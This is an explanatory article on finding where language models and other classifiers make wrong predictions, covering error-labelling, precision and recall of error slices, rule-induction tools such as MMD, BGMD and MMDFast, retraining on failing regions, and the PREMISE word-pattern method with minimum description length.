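# Explaining the wrong predictions of language models by rule induction and data distribution analysis

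## What it means to explain wrong predictions from the data

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Evaluators usually summarize its performance as accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but gets 14 of the 15 counting questions wrong. It then answers 79 of the other 85 correctly, or 93%. Someone who knew only the overall accuracy would expect one wrong answer in five on any kind of question, which overestimates the error rate for most questions and greatly underestimates it for counting. Explaining wrong predictions from the data means looking for such concentrations of errors, and for their origin, in the questions the model fails on and the text it learned from, without examining the workings of the network that computes the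 answers.

The accuracy of current models varies by topic. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test that spans many academic subjects. GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% overall and Claude scored 86.2%. On questions about anatomical structure, GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Claude 81.0%, but on contract law GPT-5.4 did better, with 88.9% to Claude's 77.8%. Large gaps can arise by chance when a topic has few questions. The anatomy percentages match 13 and 17 right answers out of 21, so that gap may be a difference of only four questions.

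Language models also still miscount. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in strings of different lengths. Each model whose limit could be established counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Counting objects in photographs is harder. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports exact counts for between 11% and 52% of pictures showing 8 to 80 objects, depending on the model.

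### How an answer comes to count as wrong

A language model can serve as a classifier, which picks one answer from a fixed list (such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review), or as a text generator, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, an example used in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), predicted each word from the two words before it. Today's models use far more of the preceding text, but their task is still to predict what comes next.

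A misprediction is an output that differs from the known correct answer. An error label is a yes/no mark for whether the model got a given example wrong. For a classifier, evaluators get the label by comparing the predicted class with the correct one. Generated text takes more work to label. If the answer is a number or an option letter, a script extracts it and compares it with the reference answer. If the output is code, evaluators run it against a set of tests. A person or another language model judges open-ended answers.

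All of these procedures make mistakes of their own. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models 150 mathematics problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Of the 450 answers, 49 reached the limit before stating a result. A right/wrong label groups these with finished answers that are mathematically false and with correct answers in a form that the script failed to recognise. Under automatic scoring, two DeepSeek models scored 7.89 points below Qwen on the same problems. After three judge models had reviewed suspected scoring mistakes, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead. The review covered 70 DeepSeek answers but only 24 from Qwen, so the reversal is weak evidence about which models are better at mathematics. Still, some of the patterns found in a model's errors may come from mistakes in the scoring.

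Judges also disagree with each other. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three judge models reached the same verdict on 92.1% of short answers in English and 97.0% in Kiswahili. Human experts can disagree more. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.60 between lexicographers choosing among fine-grained dictionary senses of a word, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a task like that, many "errors" are disputes about whether the answer key is right.

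### Scoring a description of errors

Once the examples are labeled, the next step is to describe them. A feature is a recorded property of an example, such as its length or the presence of a word. A slice is a subset of the examples that share a describable property, such as all questions containing "how many". Describing errors means identifying a slice and claiming that mispredictions are concentrated in it.

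Two numbers measure how good the description is. Its precision is the share of the examples it matches that are mispredictions. Its recall, also called coverage, is the share of all mispredictions that it matches. If there are *E* mispredictions in total, and a description matches *m* examples of which *k* are mispredictions, then

precision = *k* / *m*, and recall = *k* / *E*.

A very narrow description can have perfect precision and miss nearly every error, while a description that matches everything has perfect recall and is useless. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are:

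F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*k* / (*m* + *E*).

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example, with questions about a picture, that is small enough to work through by hand.

| Question | Model's answer | Has "how" and "many"? | Has "ducks"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ducks are in the picture? | wrong | yes | yes |
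| What are the ducks eating? | wrong | no | yes |
| How many roosters are in the puddle? | wrong | yes | no |
| Do you see ducks in the puddle? | right | no | yes |
| Are there many ducks playing? | right | no | yes |

The combination of "how" and "many" matches two questions, both answered wrongly. Its precision is 2/2 = 100%, its recall is 2/3 = 67% and its F1 is 4/5 = 80%. The word "ducks" matches four questions, two of them answered wrongly, so its precision is 50%, its recall is also 67% and its F1 is 57%.

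The model gets three of the five questions wrong, an overall error rate of 60%. The description "questions about ducks" has a precision of 50%, so the model does slightly better on those questions than on average. Matching every example gives a precision equal to the overall error rate, so a description is informative only to the extent that its precision is higher than that. F1 should be compared with the same baseline, because matching all five questions gives a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 75%, only slightly below the 80% of the real pattern.

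A real model's errors can be nearly as tidy. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models how many items a bracketed list contained. Their results for Qwen 2.5-32B on 260 lists of 3 to 15 common English words add up to 78 wrong answers, an error rate of 30%. The description "11, 13 or 15 items" matches 60 of the lists, and the model got 54 of those wrong. That is a precision of 90%, three times the overall error rate, with a recall of 69% and an F1 of 78%. A description fitted to one set of examples may fail on the next. This one mostly held up in an expanded set of 520 lists, where the model was wrong on 102 of the 120 lists with those lengths, or 85%.

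When errors are rare, the ratio of precision to the overall error rate is more telling than precision alone. With *N* examples in all, the ratio can be written in two ways:

(*k* / *m*) / (*E* / *N*) = (*k* / *E*) / (*m* / *N*).

The right-hand side is the slice's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, calls this the Disparity Ratio and applies it to two networks that turn Japanese verbs into the past tense. Both are right about 97% of the time. An irregular type that needs a doubled consonant after a stem ending in *e* makes up only 37 of the 3,958 verbs (0.9%) but accounts for 30% of one network's errors and 43% of the other's. Zhang reports ratios of 34 and 48. The higher ratio cannot be right for a single set of test verbs, because a slice can't be more than 100% wrong, so at an error rate of 3% the ratio can't exceed about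 33. The 0.9% is probably these verbs' share of the whole data set, while the errors come from test samples in which they may have been more common. The errors clearly cluster in this type of verb, but how strongly is less certain.

### Where the errors are, what goes with them, what causes them

A description with high precision and recall shows where a model errs. What in the data is associated with those errors and what causes them are separate questions. The three are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

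"The data" can mean the training data, which are the examples the model learned from, or the test data, which are examples that evaluators held back to measure its performance. Each has a distribution, meaning the proportions in which different kinds of inputs and their answers occur. Errors can correlate with a property of the test questions, such as length, or with a difference between the two distributions, such as a kind of question that is common in the test data but rare in the training data.

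Qwen miscounts lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words. The errors go with odd lengths above ten, but also with the kind of item. On lists of 15 random strings of letters and digits, the same model was right 90% of the time, while on lists of 15 common words it was never right. The random strings break up into about four times as many tokens, so a greater number of tokens cannot be what makes counting hard here. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data and did not find one. For the model OLMo, they estimated how often each number occurs, using 50,000 training documents. Over all list lengths, accuracy was higher for the more frequent numbers (a correlation of 0.66), but for lists of eight or more items, where most of the errors occur, the relation disappeared (−0.12).

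Zhang tried to identify causes by retraining the networks without the 37 verbs. One network's accuracy rose from 97.73% to 99.75%. But Zhang also removed the verbs from the test data, and removing questions that a model tends to get wrong raises its score even if the model hasn't improved. A sound test of causation has to use the same test questions before and after retraining.

A wrong prediction can also come from the model rather than the data. A trigram model regularly produces ungrammatical sentences, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes these errors to the model because two words of context are too few. Choosing better training text would not fix them.

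### One prediction or all the errors

The best-known methods for explaining predictions aim instead to explain one prediction at a time. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of a single input and fits a weighted sum of features that approximates the model's behaviour on those copies. The weights indicate which words pushed that prediction up or down, but not whether the same words would have the same effect in other inputs. For example, the word "not" may count towards a positive verdict in one review and against it in another.

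Two years later, the same three researchers addressed that weakness in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) by looking for a short rule, called an anchor, that is enough to keep a prediction the same. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that "not" and "bad" are both present. When they are, the model should predict "positive" at least 95% of the time, whatever the other words are. The paper also uses the terms precision and coverage, but in another sense. Its precision is the share of altered inputs matching the rule that receive the same prediction, right or wrong, so an anchor can have a precision of 99% even for a model that makes no errors. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs to which the rule applies.

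LIME and Anchors give local explanations, one prediction at a time, while a global description covers all of a model's errors at once. Hedderich and colleagues tried to build a global description by pooling local explanations of every error made by a system that marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. Anchors needed several days on a modern graphics processor and returned about 4,100 patterns, many redundant or too specific to be useful. Their own global method, PREMISE, took a few hours on ordinary hardware and returned 190. It uses the minimum description length principle, picking the set of word patterns that allows the shortest encoding of the labelled data.

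*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes research that traces a model's behaviour to features of the input, to the training data, or to components of the network. In a study of list counting that took the last approach, Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the numbers inside each network just before it answered. On lists that the model got wrong, the formula still recovered the true count between 85% and 96% of the time. The network therefore held the correct count, but something late in the computation kept it out of the answer. A table of right and wrong answers could not have revealed this. However, the finding does not explain why training produced a network that fails at 11 and not at 10, and it requires access to the network. Sorting errors into groups requires only inputs, outputs and correct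 answers, so outsiders can do it even for a model that they can reach only through a paid service.

There are two main approaches to explaining wrong predictions from the data. One starts from the error labels and groups the errors. Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) did this in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, using rules over feature values for models that support software engineering at Facebook. They note that the groups can point to limits of the training data or of the model itself. The other approach compares distributions to find how the data a model fails on differ from the data it learned from, and whether errors become more common as the difference grows.

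The two approaches overlap when a group of errors involves cases that the training data hardly covered. Zhang's 37 verbs are one example. GPT-4's errors in counting the letters in a list may be another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. In the original experiments, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at counting words was more closely correlated with a number's frequency in web text (0.84) than with its size (0.70). But *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), which tested eight models on the letters in 10,000 words, found that errors did not depend on how common the word was. They rose with the difficulty of the count, especially when several letters occurred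 more than once. To tell whether a group of cases was rare in the training data or is merely hard, a researcher has to know what the data contained. For many models those frequencies are unavailable, as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) acknowledges about its own hypothesis.

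## Rules over feature values that mark where a model errs

If evaluators record the features of each example in a table, a program can search the table for conditions under which a model tends to be wrong. Cito and colleagues wrote such a program, Machine Learning Model Diagnosis (MMD). Given a trained model and examples with known answers, it returns conditions such as "the text is longer than 40 words and contains a number".

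A condition on one feature, such as "length > 40", is a predicate. Predicates joined by "and" form a rule, and rules joined by "or" form a rule set. Buchwinkler's master's thesis *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features* describes how MMD builds a rule set from a table of examples.

MMD first gives each example an error label. The examples should not come from the model's training data, because a model usually makes fewer errors there. Buchwinkler trained each model on 70% of the examples and labelled its errors on the other 30%.

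MMD then generates the predicates. For a categorical feature, such as the language of a text, it makes one predicate with = and one with ≠ for every category that occurs. For a numerical feature, it uses ≤ and > with thresholds chosen by equal-frequency binning, which sorts the values and divides them into bins that hold about the same number of examples. *Feature Bias in Machine Learning Models* (Gesi, 2023), a dissertation that builds on MMD, uses four bins by default and takes the highest value in each as a threshold. With four bins, the highest useful threshold has about a quarter of the examples above it, so isolating a smaller group of extreme values requires more bins.

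The last step is to combine predicates into rules. A table with 28 numerical features and three thresholds for each has 168 predicates, which make about 14,000 pairs and 776,000 triples. To avoid trying them all, MMD uses beam search. It keeps a short list of the best rules (the beam), extends each by one predicate, keeps the best results, and stops when no extension improves the score. The score is a weighted sum of precision, recall and brevity, with the most weight on precision.

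After finding a rule, MMD removes every example the rule matches, whether the model predicted it correctly or not, and searches the rest for the next rule. It stops when the rule set reaches the recall the user asked for, or when more rules would make the set too long.

### One round by hand

Suppose a model answers 12 made-up questions and gets five wrong, an error rate of 42%. The table lists three features of each question.

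| Question | Words | Asks for | Contains "not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | date | no | right |
| 2 | 7 | count | no | wrong |
| 3 | 8 | name | yes | right |
| 4 | 10 | date | yes | right |
| 5 | 12 | count | no | right |
| 6 | 14 | count | no | wrong |
| 7 | 18 | date | yes | wrong |
| 8 | 21 | name | no | right |
| 9 | 25 | date | no | right |
| 10 | 30 | name | yes | wrong |
| 11 | 34 | date | no | right |
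| 12 | 41 | name | yes | wrong |

Four bins of three questions put the length thresholds at 8, 14 and 25 words. (The fourth would be 41, but no question is longer than that.) Length therefore supplies six predicates, the kind of answer another six, and the word "not" two, for a total of 14. For this example, let the score of a rule be

2 × precision + recall + 1 / (number of predicates).

The four best single predicates and the two best pairs score as follows.

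| Rule | Matches | Of these, wrong | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not ask for a date | 7 | 4 | 57% | 80% | 2.94 |
| contains "not" | 5 | 3 | 60% | 60% | 2.80 |
| asks for a count | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% | 2.73 |
| more than 25 words | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% | 2.73 |
| contains "not" and more than 14 words | 3 | 3 | 100% | 60% | 3.10 |
| does not ask for a date and more than 25 words | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 2.90 |

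A search that kept only the best rule at each stage would start with "does not ask for a date". No second predicate raises that rule's score, so the search would stop there, with a precision of 57%. A beam of two also keeps "contains 'not'", and extending that rule produces the best rule in the table. Its precision is already 100%, so a third predicate could only lower the score, and the round ends.

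The rule catches three of the five errors. If the user wants to catch more, MMD removes questions 7, 10 and 12 and searches the other nine, where the best rule is "asks for a count". Together the two rules match six questions, five of which the model answered wrongly, so precision is 83% and recall is 100%.

The weights can change which rule wins. Gesi weights the same three terms equally, and under that formula "does not ask for a date" would win the first round by 2.37 to 2.10. Users who care most about catching errors can therefore get a different explanation of the same mistakes than users who want few false alarms.

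Building rules one predicate at a time has some weaknesses that remain even with a beam. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) describes two common ones. The search scores a longer rule only on the examples it still matches, not on those it has just dropped, and it tends to pick predicates that sharply reduce the rule's coverage early on. The paper's algorithm groups candidates by how much coverage they keep and takes the best of each group into the beam. It also uses a test based on minimum description length that accounts for the dropped examples.

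With 14 predicates and 12 questions, a search could easily find a rule this good by chance. Real uses need more examples, and some must be held out of the search to test the rule it finds. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) does this in a neighbouring field, using beam search to describe features inside a network trained on people's disease histories. It generates candidate rules from one group of participants, chooses among them with a second group, and evaluates the chosen rules on a third.

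### What engineers did with the rules

Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (2025), summarize two cases in which Facebook used MMD. One concerned Bug2Commit, a model for finding which of the thousands of code changes made at Facebook each day caused a bug. Bug reports often come with a crash trace, a record of what the program was doing when it failed. MMD's rules showed that long crash traces from iOS, the iPhone's operating system, were a major source of Bug2Commit's errors. Engineers then gave the model more features, and it made fewer mistakes.

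The other case was a model for on-call recommendation. The rules showed that it relied on a legacy feature, which added noise to its ranking of candidates. Engineers could then identify and suppress the conditions that caused problems.

The Bug2Commit case is the more persuasive of the two because engineers changed something the rule pointed to and errors fell. But extra features might have helped on other bug reports too, which would make the drop weaker evidence about crash traces in particular. Both data sets are internal to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, and later researchers had to test MMD on public data.

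A rule can also be useful when nobody knows how to fix the model. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) suggests having a person check the examples that a rule matches, or replacing the model's answers on them with a simple default. Cito and colleagues suggest combining models with different strengths, which would let a rule about one model's errors determine when to use another.

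### Searching fewer features

MMD makes predicates from every feature, so it slows down as the number of features grows. *Leveraging Feature Bias for Scalable Misprediction Explanation of Machine Learning Models* (Gesi, Shen et al., 2023) proposes a method called Bias Guided Misprediction Diagnoser (BGMD) to narrow the search. It builds on the observation that many features have very uneven distributions, and that models often do badly on values that are rare in their training data.

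One of their examples is a data set for predicting merge conflicts, which arise when programmers have changed the same code in ways that software cannot combine automatically. One feature is the number of updates in each merge. The data set has 11,379 merges with a single update but only nine with 150, and 98% of merges have fewer than 30. A model trained on this data has little chance to learn what happens in merges with many updates.

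BGMD chooses its features by comparing the examples that the model got right with those it got wrong. For each feature, it uses the Mann–Whitney test to check whether values in one group tend to rank higher than values in the other. It keeps the feature if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This reduced 29 features to eight in one merge-conflict model, and 232 to 23 in a spam filter. BGMD then proceeds much as MMD does.

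A feature passes this test if its values differ between right and wrong answers, whether the errors occur at rare values or common ones. BGMD's success is therefore not evidence that rare training material causes the errors. The test can also miss a feature that matters. If a model fails on both very short and very long texts, the two groups of errors can cancel out in the ranking, and BGMD will drop length from the search.

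Gesi reports that the average time to produce rules fell from 238 to 34 seconds (86%) on software-engineering tasks and from 60 to 4 seconds (93%) on others. The conference abstract by Gesi and colleagues gives a single figure of 92% for the reduction.

The gain in quality is less even. The average F1 of the rules across ten software-engineering models rose from 64.5% to 70.7%, but two models account for about four-fifths of the increase. BGMD and MMD had identical F1 scores for five of the ten models.

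Eberlein and colleagues narrowed the search further with MMDFast, which trains a second model to predict from the features whether the original model will be wrong. The second model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by voting. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes/no questions such as "length > 40?", and a feature counts as important if questions about it do much to separate the errors from the correct answers. MMDFast keeps only the three most important features.

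It then replaces the beam search with a single decision tree that may ask at most two questions in a row. Each path through the tree gives a rule of one or two predicates. MMDFast picks the best by a weighted version of F1,

F*β* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall),

with *β* = 0.5, which favours precision. As in MMD, it removes the examples that the rule matches and repeats, by default until the rules cover 60% of the errors.

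On merge conflicts in Python code, the three features were the number of files changed in parallel (importance 0.18), the number of commits, or saved sets of changes (0.07), and the number of lines added (0.066). The resulting rule set was "more than 0 files changed in parallel and more than 1 commit, or more than 23 lines added". Duration was narrowly excluded, with an importance of 0.061. The third most important feature was duration in PHP code and the number of lines removed in Java and Ruby. A different sample could therefore easily change the third feature and the wording of the rule.

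### How good the rules are

Eberlein and colleagues compared MMDFast with MMD on 11 data sets, each with 300 to 50,342 examples and 9 to 100 features. On each, they trained a random forest on the original task and looked for rules describing its errors. They repeated this 25 times per data set, splitting the data differently each time, and measured the rules on held-out examples. The table gives the median results, with times in CPU seconds.

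| Data set | F1, MMD | F1, MMDFast | Precision, MMDFast | Time, MMD | Time, MMDFast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts, Ruby | 0.233 | 0.456 | 0.349 | 2,277 | 1.39 |
| Merge conflicts, Python | 0.251 | 0.451 | 0.344 | 1,944 | 1.62 |
| Merge conflicts, PHP | 0.226 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 1,877 | 1.73 |
| Merge conflicts, Java | 0.246 | 0.424 | 0.300 | 2,098 | 1.54 |
| Bug-report closing time | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.278 | 352 | 1.04 |
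| Bank marketing | 0.459 | 0.486 | 0.385 | 791 | 1.50 |
| Spam email | 0.472 | 0.499 | 0.355 | 635 | 12.40 |
| Water quality | 0.498 | 0.522 | 0.403 | 94 | 0.49 |
| Job change | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.322 | 144 | 1.29 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.319 | 0.329 | 0.203 | 237 | 1.58 |
| Heart failure | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 54 | 0.39 |

MMDFast was at least 51 times faster on every data set, and more than 1,600 times faster on Ruby. It also had a higher F1 on all of them except heart failure, but the large improvements were all on merge conflicts. On the other seven data sets, the change in F1 ranged from −0.012 to +0.054.

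Most of the benefit comes from the trees. When Eberlein and colleagues kept MMD's own search but gave it only the three selected features, it ran 1.5 to 9.8 times faster, and F1 hardly changed overall. On Ruby, the time fell from 2,277 to 432 seconds while F1 stayed at 0.233. Adding the trees cut the time to 1.39 seconds and nearly doubled F1.

Precision is still modest, between 0.20 and 0.58. On most of the data sets, the original model was right about more than half of the examples that the rules flagged. How poor that result is depends on the model's overall error rate. Good models for the Python merge-conflict data are about 95% accurate, and if the forest in this test did about as well, a precision of 0.344 is roughly seven times the error rate. A programmer who double-checked the flagged merges would then find an error in about one of every three, compared with about one in twenty when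 checking at random.

The hotel rule is harder to defend. It flags bookings made between 8 and 228 days ahead, with a recall of 0.846 and a precision of 0.203. That range may well include most bookings, which alone would explain the high recall. Gesi gives a more extreme case from the same task, in which both MMD and BGMD produced rules for a decision tree's errors with a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 19%. A rule that matches nearly every booking would have about the same recall and precision when the model is wrong about a fifth of the time.

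Results for MMD itself also differ between the two evaluations. For a random forest's errors on Ruby merge conflicts, Gesi reports that MMD (which the dissertation calls EXPLAIN) reached a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%. Eberlein and colleagues report a precision of 14% and a recall of 61%. They took their data sets from Gesi's group, so a difference in task does not explain the gap. Rules score much better on the examples they were derived from than on new ones, and if Gesi's figures come partly from such examples, that would explain part of the gap. The lower figures are the safer guide to what users should expect, because they come from held-out examples.

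### Retraining on the failing region

A rule marks out a region of the data, and developers can try to repair the model there. Gesi and colleagues proposed a method for this called Mispredicted Area UPweight Sampling (MAPS). Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong it is, summed over all the examples. MAPS retrains the model on a sum in which every example that matches BGMD's rules counts *w* times:

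loss = *w* × (sum over matching examples) + (sum over all other examples).

With *w* = 5, a mistake inside the region is weighted five times as heavily as one outside it. An older method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight only to the individual examples that the model got wrong, and the retrained model may memorise them. MAPS also gives extra weight to the correctly answered examples in the same region, so the model has more examples to generalise from.

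Gesi tested MAPS on ten software-engineering models and compared it with Just Train Twice and SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of under-represented kinds. F1 here measures how well a model does its original task. On the data that the models tended to get wrong, MAPS had the best F1 for six models and SMOTE for the other four. SMOTE more often had the best recall, and MAPS nearly always had the best precision.

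Compared with ordinary training, MAPS raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.05 on this difficult data and by 0.02 to 0.15 on all the data. The overall gain was larger for seven of the ten models, which is odd for a method meant to repair a particular region. Part of the benefit may come from changing the balance of the training data in general. A control that gives extra weight to randomly chosen examples would help to settle this.

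The result also depends on the weight *w*. F1 usually rose with *w* and then levelled off, but for one spam filter it dropped sharply at *w* = 3 before recovering. Gesi tried several weights and used the retrained model that performed best, which exaggerates the benefit unless the model is selected on different examples from those used to measure it.

### Applying the method to a language model

None of these tests involved a language model. Eberlein and colleagues used only random forests, and Gesi used decision trees, random forests and two other standard classifiers, all on tabular data. Gesi's dissertation also studies CodeBERT, a language model for program code, but with a different method. That method compares the network's attention to different parts of the code when it is right and when it is wrong, which requires access to the network.

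In principle, the rule search also works for a language model, since it needs only features and error labels. But someone first has to compute the features from the text, such as the number of words, the language, the topic or whether a number occurs, and rules can use only these features. Suppose a model fails on double negatives, but the only features are length and topic. If double negatives are more common in long legal questions, the search will return "long and legal". That may be a useful warning, but a developer who added long legal texts to the training data would not be addressing the cause of the errors. Such confounding affects every method that describes errors by their features.

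The rules we can find for a model's errors depend on which features we record. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-32B made 78 errors when counting the items in lists, most of them on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words. If a table of features records only the number of items, the natural rule is "more than 10 items", which also matches the lists of 12 and 14. This rule covers 100 lists, so its precision cannot exceed 78%. If the table also records whether the number is odd, the rule "more than 10 items and odd" matches exactly the lists of 11, 13 and 15, with a precision of 90%. But whoever adds that column must already suspect that odd numbers matter.

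Making every word a feature would avoid guessing. However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 20,000 predicates, one for the presence of each word and one for its absence, and about 200 million pairs of predicates. MMD is slow with even a few dozen features, and MMDFast would keep only three words of the whole vocabulary. PREMISE, by Hedderich and colleagues, searches for word patterns directly.

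### Rules drawn out of a language model

*Open Rule Induction* (Cui and Chen, 2021) gets its rules from the language model itself, so it doesn't need a table. Its system, Orion, looks for rules such as "if X is the founder of Y, then X is very often the CEO of Y". These rules describe associations the model has learned between phrases, while MMD's rules describe when the model errs. Orion needs no test questions or error labels, and its rules can use any phrase the model can produce.

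Orion uses BART, a language model that can fill in blanks. It starts from a premise such as "is founder of" and has BART fill in the names on either side, which yields pairs such as Steve Jobs and Apple. Then it gives BART each pair with the words between the names left blank, and BART supplies other relations, such as "is CEO of". The probability of a conclusion *c* given a premise *p* is a sum over all the pairs:

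P(*c* | *p*) = Σ P(*c* | pair) × P(pair | *p*).

A conclusion scores well if it fits many pairs typical of the premise. Orion finds the best conclusions with a beam search that extends phrases word by word. The search keeps a single list of phrases for all the pairs, so a phrase has to fit the group and not just one well-known pair.

Cui and Chen read some of the false rules as signs of bias in BART's training text. One rule is that if X is the politician of Y, then X was the founder and president of Y. They conclude that founders and presidents make up too large a share of the politicians in the training text. Another rule is that if X is an instance of Y, then X is a lower house of Y, which they attribute to an excess of political material.

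These explanations are plausible, but the paper supports them only with examples. It does not count how often founders and presidents appear in the training text, or check whether different text would remove the rule. A false rule is also weak evidence of a bias in the corpus, because false rules are very common. In a manual check of up to 480 rules, only about half were correct. Some of the incorrect rules were merely too specific, such as one concluding that someone who lives in a place grew up in its east end.

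Orion's design makes the source of a bias even harder to identify. Before extracting rules, Cui and Chen trained BART further on 93.6 million examples built from sentences that mention one or two named entities, which they selected from Wikipedia and a collection of books. A surplus of presidents could have come from that selection instead of from BART's original training data. Running the same premises through the original BART would not show which source the surplus came from, because without the extra training it often produces text that describes no relation.

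## Word patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones

If every word in a vocabulary of 10,000 is a feature, there are 167 billion combinations of three words, while a test set may contain only a few hundred errors. Some combinations will match mostly wrong answers by luck. Many others will be redundant. If a model fails on questions containing "how many", it also fails on most of those containing "how many are" or "how many in the", and a program that lists every combination associated with errors will list all three.

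The standard programs for finding word combinations are called association rule miners. Fischer and Vreeken report in *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them* that these programs typically return far more rules than the data has rows, even if the data is pure noise. PREMISE, which Hedderich and colleagues published in 2022, instead looks for a small set of word patterns that together separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

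### Words and their alternatives

A PREMISE pattern is a list of words that must all occur in a text, in any order. A place in the list can also hold mutually exclusive alternatives, such as "color", "colors" and "colour". A pattern that requires "what" and one of these three words matches questions about colour in either spelling.

Combining alternative words into one pattern helps most when each word is rare. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each of three spellings of a word occurs in four questions, three of which the model gets wrong. For one spelling, the probability of getting at least three errors by chance is 2.7%, which is weak evidence when checking thousands of words. A pattern that combines the three spellings matches 12 questions with nine errors, and the probability falls below 0.01%.

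Grouping words as alternatives is risky, because most pairs of rare words never share a sentence anyway. Fischer and Vreeken (2020) developed a statistical test in *Discovering Succinct Pattern Sets Expressing Co-Occurrence and Mutual Exclusivity* to tell real alternatives from words that don't appear together only by chance. PREMISE also guides its search with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The embeddings do not come from the model whose errors PREMISE describes.

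### The length of a description

To choose among patterns, PREMISE uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, explains it with a text that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times. One short line of code can reproduce that text, but if the same letters came in random order, the program would have to contain them all. A regularity in the data is whatever makes a shorter description possible. The best model *M* of the data *D* is the one that minimises

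L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*),

where L(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(*D* | *M*) the number needed to state the data with the model's help. For PREMISE, the model is a set of patterns. Nobody has to write the coded message, since only its length matters.

Imagine telling someone which questions contain a certain word. The recipient already knows which questions the model got wrong. If *m* of *N* questions contain the word, there are C(*N*, *m*) ways to choose them, and naming one of these takes log₂ C(*N*, *m*) bits. The alternative is to send two lists, one for the *E* wrong answers and one for the *N* − *E* right ones. If *k* of the questions with the word are errors, the two lists take

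log₂ C(*E*, *k*) + log₂ C(*N* − *E*, *m* − *k*) bits.

In an example with 1,000 questions and 200 errors, the table compares two words that each occur in 60 questions, one that is associated with errors and one that isn't.

| Bits needed | 48 of the 60 are errors | 12 of the 60 are errors |
|---|---|---|
| One list for all 1,000 questions | 323 | 323 |
| List for the 200 wrong answers | 155 | 62 |
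| List for the 800 right answers | 87 | 258 |
| The two lists together | 242 | 320 |
| Saving | 81 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, the word's error rate is 20%, the same as the model's overall. Splitting the list still saves 3 bits, because the formula assumes that the recipient knows how many of the 60 questions are errors. That information isn't free, so the cost of the model has to include it. Fischer and Vreeken give a formula for the cost of stating such a count, and PREMISE uses it too:

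L(*n*) = log₂ Σ C(*n*, *k*) (*k*/*n*)^*k* ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *n*.

This comes to 4.2 bits for a count among 200 questions, 5.2 among 800 and 5.3 among 1,000, so two counts take about 4 bits more than one. Identifying the word in the model adds another 13 bits if all 10,000 words in the vocabulary have codes of the same length. The word that goes with errors saves 81 bits, which leaves about 64 after these additions, so the pattern is worth keeping. The other word saves only 3 bits, less than the second count alone adds, and including it would make the description about 14 bits longer.

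The saving also has a simple meaning in terms of probability. If 60 questions were drawn at random from the 1,000, the probability of getting exactly *k* errors would be

P(*k*) = C(*E*, *k*) × C(*N* − *E*, *m* − *k*) / C(*N*, *m*),

and the saving is −log₂ P(*k*). A saving of 3 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8, and 81 bits to one of about 3 in 10²⁵. The 13 bits for naming a word mean that the observed split must have a probability below about 1 in 10,000 before the word can pay for itself. Statisticians make much the same allowance when they test 10,000 hypotheses and divide the significance threshold by 10,000.

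The length of a pattern's encoding depends on how the designer sets up the code. Galbrun notes that this freedom lets designers give longer encodings to patterns they find uninteresting, and that it can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". A different code could favour longer patterns or rarer words for the same errors.

### A greedy search with a significance filter

There are too many possible sets of patterns to compare them all, because the number of word combinations grows exponentially with the vocabulary, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of combinations. PREMISE therefore searches greedily. It starts with single words, tries to extend or merge what it has, and adds the candidate that shortens the total description most, until no candidate shortens it. This produces a good set, but not necessarily the best one.

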